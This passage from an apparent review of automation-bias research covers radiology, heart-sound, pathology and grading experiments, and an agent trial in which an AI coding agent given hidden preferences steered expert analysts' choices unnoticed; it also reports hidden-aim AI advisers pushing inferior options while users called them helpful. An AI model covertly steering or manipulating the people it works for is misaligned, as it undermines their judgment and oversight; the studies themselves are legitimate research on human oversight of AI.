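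Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. The two groups had similar experience, and the conclusions held when the researchers controlled for experience and self-rated skill. But the study included only 11 experienced doctors, so it could easily have missed a benefit confined to experts. Such a benefit is plausible because the more experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were better at resisting wrong suggestions.

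The failure was also unusually abrupt. An AI that is wrong ten times in a row should be easier to catch than one whose accuracy slips by a few points, so the experiment may overstate how well doctors would detect a real fault. But each level of accuracy lasted only ten recordings, and a doctor who used a failing system for weeks would have longer to notice. Schlicker and colleagues add that they cannot separate the effects of the wrong recommendations in the last block and the mismatched displays.

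The announced accuracy of 96% may explain more than any of these. Suppose a doctor would be right on 80% of recordings alone and believes that the AI is right on 96%, with the two making their errors independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor is

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14.

A doctor who believed the announced figure would therefore have good reason to defer to the AI, however carefully they had listened first. If the doctor instead believed the AI was 60% accurate, their first answer would have a 73% chance of being right, and they should keep it. Deciding first gives the reviewer an independent judgment but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about the AI's reliability.

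Participants had some evidence that the figure was wrong. The doctor in this example would disagree with the AI on about 22% of recordings if it was 96% accurate, and on 80% if it was always wrong. Those who decided first could best see the disagreements accumulate, yet only eight of the 24 reported reduced reliability when asked, compared with ten of the others. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead. Their confidence in their first judgments had dropped significantly by the third block, although those judgments were no less accurate, while their trust in the AI had dropped significantly only by the fourth.

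*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a more favourable result, but it may have measured something different. In its online experiment, 130 people attempted two well-known brain teasers. Those without AI answered 33.0% correctly, compared with 48.8% for those who had ChatGPT from the start and 66.7% for those who could first answer alone. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment did not test resistance to wrong advice. People in the last group also used about twice as many prompts, so some of their advantage may have come from consulting a reliable source more often, a habit that could be harmful with an unreliable one.

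Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. However, three forms of cognitive forcing failed in an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

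### Bonuses and instant feedback

If reviewers defer to an AI because they overestimate it, telling them when their answers are wrong should help. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested this feedback together with payment for right answers. They gave 450 people online logic puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. About half of the participants received $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

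| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when participants opened the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, when participants opened the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Bonuses and feedback made participants reject wrong advice more than twice as often. Participants also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of all advice. Still, those who received both bonuses and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong advice they saw.

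In the bottom two rows, the rewarded group did better than the other group when the AI was wrong, but it also did much better with no AI. Its accuracy was 18.7 points lower with a wrong AI than with no AI, while the other group's was 11.7 points lower. So bonuses and feedback made people better at the puzzles without clearly reducing the harm done by wrong advice. This comparison is rough because the no-AI figures come from only one puzzle per person.

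Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately. The two could work differently, since feedback shows people how often the AI is wrong and a bonus gives them a reason to check. In the model of override costs, paying for right decisions raises the loss from both kinds of mistake. In the earlier example, where paperwork raised the threshold for overriding to 70%, doubling both losses would lower it to 60% because the paperwork would matter less by comparison.

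Few workplaces could provide the same feedback. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years, and when the right answer is available at once, there is little need for a recommendation. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw described the puzzles as a clean demonstration rather than a full map of how people use AI. Shaw also advised people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answers before consulting AI. The three experiments did not test that advice, and the heart-sound results give some reason to doubt it is enough.

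### Warnings and explanations

A simpler measure is to tell reviewers in advance that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. The AI was wrong on one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the cases. Students misclassified 13% of those samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were right, and 29% if they had read neither. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

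In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered the error rate on such samples from about 30% to 17%. A third experiment added people who worked without AI. They made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

Knowing the error rate did not by itself stop students from following wrong advice. Those who had received no information estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they had followed its wrong advice most often. The students could also check the advice easily by comparing the two colours. A warning that the AI is sometimes wrong may be less useful to a doctor who is unsure what a faint murmur sounds like.

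Explaining why the AI made a recommendation is meant to reduce overreliance, but the evidence that it does is inconsistent. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it, and note that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI. A set of five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, may explain the conflict. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

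A second possible reason is that explanations change people's attitudes as well as their understanding. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. When the analysis held their other attitudes constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches, enough that greater perceived transparency was associated with more of them overall.

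This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whom they held responsible. They measured those attitudes in a questionnaire after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have adjusted their opinions to match. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The link with responsibility has some support from Skitka, who found a similar one among students.

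### Pathologists working against a countdown

All these remedies take time, and many reviewers have little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined time pressure with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common DNA test.

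The experts made harmful switches in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or 7%. This rate is not comparable with the 42% of wrong recommendations that participants accepted in the last heart-sound block, because in many of the 560 assessments a harmful switch was impossible: the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If only 140 assessments had allowed one, for example, the rate would have been 27%.

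The experts also made 29 helpful switches, so by this measure they lost slightly more right answers than they gained by following the AI. Yet the typical error in their estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of 25%. Some switches in both directions may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts can give different estimates when they look at the same image twice. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

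Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. Their average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that experts moved further toward the AI's estimate when they were short of time, covering 54% of the distance on average instead of 48%, by a measure similar to the weight of advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second limit likewise had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice (72% with the limit and 75% without).

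### Detecting a failing AI from outside the review

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the work of detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor thousands of decisions while a doctor sees only a few. First judgments could help with this even if they do not help the doctor who makes them. In the earlier example, disagreements between the doctor and the AI would jump from 22% of recordings to 80% as the AI failed. A hospital that logged first judgments could spot this before anyone knew which side was right. Deciding first may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it makes each review longer.

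Monitoring the AI does not show whether reviewers catch its individual errors. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors among the cases reviewers see and measure how many they catch. This would move planted errors from the laboratory into ordinary work. If a reviewer in a hospital missed a planted error, someone would have to withdraw it before it affected a patient's treatment.

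## Data analysts advised by an AI agent where no answer is clearly right

Planted errors can measure overreliance only where someone knows the right answer. But many professional decisions have several defensible answers, such as which statistical method to use on a dataset. If a machine recommends one defensible option, accepting it is not overreliance and overriding it is not underreliance. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that researchers usually define these terms by reference to a known right answer.

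Checking the finished work for mistakes does not help either. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts.

The choice between defensible options can determine the conclusion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

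### Measuring influence with a coin flip

Suppose 90% of analysts measure a farm's productivity by crop yield per hectare after an AI recommends it. They might all have chosen that measure anyway. To find out whether the advice matters, researchers can randomly assign each analyst an AI that recommends either option A or option B, so that the two groups are alike on average except for the advice. If analysts ignore the AI, the same share will choose A in both groups, and their choices will match the AI's half of the time. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is due to the AI, so researchers can measure its influence without knowing which option is better.

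Herdağdelen and colleagues used this design with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They ran the trial at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent they tested. Participants used the agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and estimate whether an advisory service had made farms more productive. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each participant faced.

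| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes before and after farms enrolled | Compare productivity levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

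The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026) that each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), researchers gave the agent hidden instructions about which option to favour on each decision. The instructions also required it to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences.

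### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore chosen about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Unless some participants deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option.

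This was one of four effects that the researchers had registered for analysis.

| Registered effect of the agent's preference | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favoured option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | Below 0.001 |
| Making the favoured policy recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
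| Abandoning a position already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | Below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent had no influence. Neither effect on the recommendation met the conventional threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.05, but the trial was too small to rule out either effect. In a simple comparison of two groups of 25, the margin of error can be as large as 28 percentage points, so these results are compatible with both no direct influence and a large one.

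KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results, though such a choice could hardly produce a 72-point effect.

The agent may have influenced the recommendations mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four preferences assigned to the agent predicted 82% of recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this holds in a larger sample, an organisation that asks a human to approve only the final recommendation will miss much of the agent's influence.

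Taking a position first gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a position they already held, they switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when it agreed (inferred from the 53-point effect). The 60% figure is probably based on a couple of dozen decisions, because the agent stated its view first in 77% of cases. Still, the result is consistent with the heart-sound experiment, where deciding first did not help participants resist a failing AI. Here, though, switching was not necessarily harmful, because both options were defensible.

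### Persuasion, deference or convenience

The 86% figure could reflect reasonable persuasion. The agent gave honest arguments, and an analyst who hears a detailed case for one method and nothing for the other has some reason to choose the first. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, largely because it produced more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

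The problem with this defence is that the analysts rarely heard the case for the other option. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An analyst who had weighed both cases and found one stronger would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed.

The analysts may also have followed the agent because it was convenient. In the model of override costs, an analyst who finds two options equally good, and would regret either mistake equally, is exactly at the threshold for overriding. Even a small burden, such as arguing with the agent or having it redo the code, is then enough reason to follow it. This would be sensible for a trivial choice, but each of these choices could change the advice the board received.

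Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely complied. A further trial could have the agent make an equally good case for both options before stating a preference. If analysts still followed the preference, one-sided argument could not be the reason. The original trial also had no human adviser for comparison, so a colleague with the same arguments might have been just as influential.

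IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 could easily hide moderate differences. Expertise seemed to help more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test where solutions could be invalid. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's output. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The results may differ because expertise helps people recognise mistakes, and following the agent's preference in the farm analysis was not a mistake.

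### Whether the influence does harm

Working without the agent is not an obvious remedy. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI, which took a median of 65 minutes, and in 55% of those done without it, which took a median of 90 minutes. The comparison is weak because the group without AI had only 11 people, who, according to 新智元, had chosen to work that way. Still, it suggests that an agent can improve the quality of an analysis while also influencing its conclusion.

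In ordinary use, nothing randomly varies the agent's preferences. When the researchers gave the agent no instructions about what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same agent may therefore agree without having reached their conclusions independently. Human analysts have preferences too. Miao and colleagues cite a study in which 42 research teams analysed the same immigration data and produced estimates that varied with their ideology. But readers could see from those teams' disagreement that the question was open, and they would get no such warning from analysts who all followed one agent.

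People may also accept a one-sided case for a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that did not exist. These advisers increased roughly five- to eightfold the odds that people would prefer the inferior option, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful. Unlike the agent in the farm analysis, they were not restricted to honest arguments for a defensible choice.

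### The reasons analysts gave

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Analysts who left out the agent were not necessarily hiding its role or unaware of it. Someone explaining why yield per hectare is a good measure will naturally give the argument for it rather than its source. Whatever the reason for the omission, an auditor reading a file of such answers would find sound reasons in the analyst's name and almost no sign that a coin flip had determined most of the choices.

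The problem is older than AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes research in which manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents as strongly as they did students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

The reasons that reviewers are required to write down, such as those from prescribers who ignore an alert, can therefore justify a decision without showing what caused it. Turner draws a similar lesson about asking people how much they relied on AI. A log of what the agent proposed and any view the reviewer stated earlier would be better evidence because it does not depend on the reviewer's later account.

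Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. They did not test either measure, and the 60% switching rate gives some reason to doubt that asking first would be enough. Organisations could test both measures by randomly varying which option their agent favours. Unlike planting errors in patients' files, this would not require giving anyone wrong advice, as long as both options were defensible.

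### Teachers correcting marks that were clearly wrong

An experiment with Greek teachers separates the effect of an AI label from the effect of an argument. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those who saw only one, where the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a human colleague or to an AI.

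The teachers then gave their own mark. The experiment was preregistered, and its main outcome was how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the suggestion unchanged was 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
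| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed that an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues describe the distance as 22% larger after adjusting for differences between teachers, subjects and counties, and the unadjusted difference is about 14%. The AI label had no significant effect on lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed all the teachers together, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

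With either label, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient. This may be due to generosity rather than overreliance, since a teacher might give a student with one right answer a 3 or a 4 for effort. No teacher marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much the suggested 5 influenced them.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility. The evidence for this is thin. Teachers rated these qualities only after marking, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade students. The effect appeared larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology,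 but the researchers warn that these differences are uncertain.

An AI label does not always make professionals more deferential, since it had the opposite effect on the second readers in Sossavi's mammography experiment.

The AI label changed the teachers' corrections by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and persuasion cannot explain that change because the teachers saw a mark with no argument for it. Much of the 72-point effect on the analysts may therefore have come from the agent's arguments or the ease of accepting its choices, rather than from the fact that it was an AI. The comparison is rough because the teachers could work out the fair mark from the list in front of them, while the analysts had no right answer to check against.

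## Chest X-ray readers told that the AI's result would be kept on file

If a hospital saves an AI's result beside the radiologist's report, anyone who later opens the file can see whether the two disagreed. That may discourage radiologists from disagreeing, even where no rule forbids it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Their central comparison varied only whether readers believed the AI's result would be kept on file. Their experiment also included a baseline without AI, which three of the researchers, Bernstein, Atalay and Baird, later criticised Dratsch's mammography experiment for lacking.

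### Four readings of the same 90 X-rays

Six radiologists in Rhode Island, with 1 to 14 years of experience, read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022. Half showed a biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. The other half came from patients whose CT scans had shown no nodule or mass. For each X-ray, the reader decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Not recommending a scan for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative, and recommending one for a patient without cancer counted as a false positive.

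In the first session the readers worked without AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. The researchers presented each of these three sessions as a trial of a different AI program, but no program existed. Atalay had chosen the results, which were the same in all three sessions. They were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12, with four cancers labelled normal and eight cancer-free X-rays labelled abnormal.

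Two of the AI sessions differed only in their instructions. In one, the researchers said they would save the AI's results, and in the other they said they would not. They repeated this in the introduction, on a sample evaluation sheet and when reading out the results. Some readers had the "keep" session first and others the "delete" session. In the last session, the researchers again said they would save the results, and drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

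One reader doubted the cover story and had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting the AI's result. The researchers excluded this reader, so the results come from five readers.

| Session | False negatives on the 4 cancers labelled normal (95% confidence interval) | False positives on the 8 cancer-free X-rays labelled abnormal (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
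| AI result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Wrong AI results increased both missed cancers and false positives in every session, although the rise in false positives in the box session was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The missed cancers are the clearer evidence of overreliance. Readers had found nearly all four of these cancers when working alone, so they were able to see that the AI was wrong. But they had also recommended a scan for about half of the eight cancer-free X-rays without AI, which suggests that these images looked suspicious anyway. When the AI's result was right, readers were more accurate with it than without it.

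Most of the increase in errors occurred even when readers believed the researchers would delete the AI's result. In that "delete" session, false negatives were 24 points higher than without AI, and false positives were 29 points higher. Telling readers that the result would be kept added another 6.3 points to false negatives and 5.5 to false positives. Taken at face value, that accounts for about a fifth of the total increase in false negatives and a sixth of the increase in false positives.

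### How strong the evidence is

The difference between keeping and deleting the AI's result was statistically significant for false positives (p = 0.03) but not for false negatives (p = 0.13). The estimated difference was slightly larger for false negatives but came from half as many X-rays, so these results don't show that keeping a record affects only false positives.

Both differences amount to very few decisions. Five readers and eight X-rays make 40 readings, so 5.5 points is about two extra false positives. The four missed cancers had 20 readings, so 6.3 points is little more than one reading. These counts are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

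The p-value of 0.03 also depends heavily on that model. A simple paired test, which compares each reader's two answers to the same X-ray, could give a p-value below 0.05 only if the "keep" session had at least six more false positives than the "delete" session. The box session shows that the result is fragile. Its false-positive rate was also 80.5%, the same 5.5 points below the rate without a box, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Bernstein and colleagues also tested the effect of the record twice, once for each kind of error, and a standard correction for two tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

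Session order may have contributed a little to the results, because three of the five readers had the "keep" session first and two had the "delete" session first. If readers improved with practice, this imbalance would make the "keep" session look slightly worse. All six readers worked at one site and are co-authors of the paper, although the researchers did not reveal the deception until the experiment was over.

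The evidence that keeping the AI's result on file, rather than deleting it, affects readers' decisions comes from this one pilot study, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The finding that wrong machine results mislead radiologists has much more support. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers recognised 46% of certain cancers without software but only 21% when the software had failed to mark them. Taib's readers showed a similar drop.

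### Fear of a lawsuit or of a senior colleague

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a record makes agreeing with the AI legally safer. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, so a patient's lawyer could obtain the AI's result and ask why the radiologist had ignored it. Baird told The Brown Daily Herald that being right in 100 disagreements would not help, because "that one time is now in the patient's file". Bernstein's later research with mock jurors, described by Garris (2025) in *Fault Lines*, gives this fear some basis.

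Deferring to the AI can also harm the patient. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Baird points to the anxiety, discomfort and expense of unnecessary follow-up. In the experiment, false positives are the errors that could lead to such follow-up.

Fear of lawsuits explains the false positives better than the false negatives. A radiologist who dismisses an "abnormal" result risks missing a cancer that the AI had flagged. But overriding a "normal" result means ordering another scan, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit even if the scan finds nothing. Fear of lawsuits would explain the extra missed cancers only if radiologists also expected the record to protect them, since they could point out that the AI had missed the cancer too. With only 20 readings, the experiment cannot show whether readers thought this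 way.

Readers may instead have worried about what their colleagues would think. The X-rays were anonymous and several years old, so there was no current patient whose lawyer might ask for the file. To encourage effort, the researchers had told all the readers that Bernstein and Atalay, a thoracic radiologist and vice chair of research, would compare their performance with the other readers'. The paper's abstract describes deletion as not saving the AI's results "for the evaluation". A reader could easily have imagined a senior colleague noticing each disagreement with the AI.

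Fear of legal liability and fear of looking foolish in front of the department would both discourage a radiologist from overriding the AI, but they call for different remedies. Changing liability law would do little for a radiologist who is mainly afraid of looking foolish.

The size of the effect in hospitals is hard to predict because the study's readers faced no real consequences. Bernstein and colleagues think it is probably larger there, partly because radiologists could be sued. That is plausible, but real patients also give radiologists a stronger reason to reject advice they think is wrong. The researchers also argue that they understated the effect by planting errors in cases that radiologists were likely to get right. This is true of the four cancers, but unaided readers got the eight cancer-free X-rays wrong about half the time.

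### The effect of the box

When the AI boxed suspicious areas, false negatives on the four planted cases fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the AI had labelled those four X-rays normal, so they had no boxes.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on some X-rays saved readers effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. Practice is an equally plausible explanation, because the box session always came last, when readers had already seen every X-ray three times. The experiment also had no session that showed boxes and told readers the AI's result would be deleted, so it cannot show whether a box would help readers who expected no record.

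Readers detected more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled abnormal when they were shown a box than when they were not (p < 0.001). The box was less clearly useful for reducing false positives, which fell by only about two readings in 40. It might be expected to help most with these, because it shows the reader exactly which area to check.

### Accountability that reduced automation errors

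Accountability can also make people less deferential to machines. In experiments published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Wilkins (2019) reviews this work in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* and reports that both omission and commission errors fell. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) presents the same group's early results from a simulated cockpit, where people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that students who felt accountable checked the automation more often, as pilots did.

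A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 undergraduates who performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers made accountable.

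These results may not carry over to professionals, since imposed accountability had no significant effect on Mosier's pilots. The task may also matter, because people in a simulated cockpit could find the right answer by checking the gauges, but a radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow on an X-ray may still be unsure what it is.

In Bernstein's experiment, the readers expected the researchers to compare their performance in every session, including the one in which the AI's results would be deleted, yet wrong AI results still misled them. Because no session was free of this expectation, we can't tell whether the expectation reduced their errors.

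### Answering for results and answering for disagreement

Making people answer for results gives them a reason to avoid every mistake, including following bad advice. In the model of override costs, it raises the loss from both kinds of error. Making them answer only for disagreement raises only the loss from overriding, which gives them a reason to avoid overrides.

To illustrate Baird's remark about being right 100 times, suppose two radiologists read the same 101 cases, all ones in which a careful reader would disagree with the AI. The AI is wrong in 100 of them. One radiologist overrides it every time and makes one mistake, while the other always follows it and makes 100. An employer who counts errors will prefer the first radiologist, but a lawyer searching for errors made against the AI's advice will find one in the first radiologist's files and none in the second's.

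The lawyer's view is distorted because people tend to open a patient's file after something has gone wrong. Nobody looks up the 100 correct overrides, because they led to no harm. Keeping the AI's results penalises disagreement only when people review just the cases that ended badly.

Psychologists have found a related difference between audiences. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant. The researchers described this participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description.

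People who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's, which took little thought. People who did not know thought about the issues in a more complex and self-critical way, as if anticipating objections from several sides. Those who had already committed to an opinion concentrated on defending it.

A saved AI result may influence a radiologist the way a listener with known views influences a speaker. If the file contains the word "Abnormal", the radiologist can guess what a critic will ask later, and the easiest way to avoid the question is to agree with the AI. Someone accountable for accuracy can't rely on agreeing, because they don't know in advance which answer will turn out to be right. The comparison is loose, since a diagnosis has a correct answer, unlike a political opinion. But it fits a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. According to Wilkins's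 summary, the review found that accountability generally helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. Wilkins objects that workers usually do know what their managers think.

Because people tend to defend a commitment, rules that make reviewers record a judgment before seeing the AI's result might help them stick to a right answer, but might equally make them defend a wrong one.

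### The case for deleting the AI's result

Radiologists were already debating in 2005 whether to save the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD) software placed on mammograms. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* (2005) cites an estimate by an engineer at R2 Technology, a CAD vendor, that radiologists had discarded the marks from more than eight million readings.

Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who defended this practice, warned that if CAD had marked an area where cancer later developed, a jury would assume the radiologist had made an error of judgment. According to AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, Berlin compared the marks to an informal conversation with a colleague, which may influence the radiologist's report but does not become part of the medical record.

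There was also the technical objection that CAD did not always mark the same areas when it processed the same film twice. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, described a case in which the software marks a spot in only one of several runs, the radiologist saves that printout, and a cancer later appears there. Years later, with different software and equipment, the radiologist could not show that the mark had been a fluke. A modern AI may give consistent results on the same image, but an update can still make an old result impossible to reproduce.

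Permanent records can also cause stress. *Radiologist burnout*, an article about AI's effects on the profession, raises this concern about institutions that store AI findings on the images.

### The case for keeping it

A stored result can help the radiologist in court. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, told AuntMinnie that the result might show the software had also missed the cancer or had marked a different area. In *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, an Ohio case, a defence expert ran CAD on the disputed mammogram for the trial, and the software did not mark the cancer. The jury did not find the radiologists negligent, although nobody knows how much the CAD evidence influenced the verdict.

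An injured patient may need the same record to show that a radiologist dismissed a correct warning. Deletion therefore protects radiologists partly by taking evidence away from patients. It can also backfire, since a jury may suspect that a radiologist who discarded the result had something to hide. Freedman advised hospitals to adopt a written policy and follow it consistently, because saving some results and discarding others would look worse than saving or discarding them all.

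Hospitals also need the results to find out whether an AI is working. The heart-sound experiment showed how easily individual doctors can miss a failing system. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, advises British departments to track how often radiologists and AI disagree, look for patterns in the errors and discuss them at learning meetings. In the United States, 26 health systems with 171 facilities have enrolled in Assess-AI, a registry that monitors such disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's 2026 conference report, *SIIM*.

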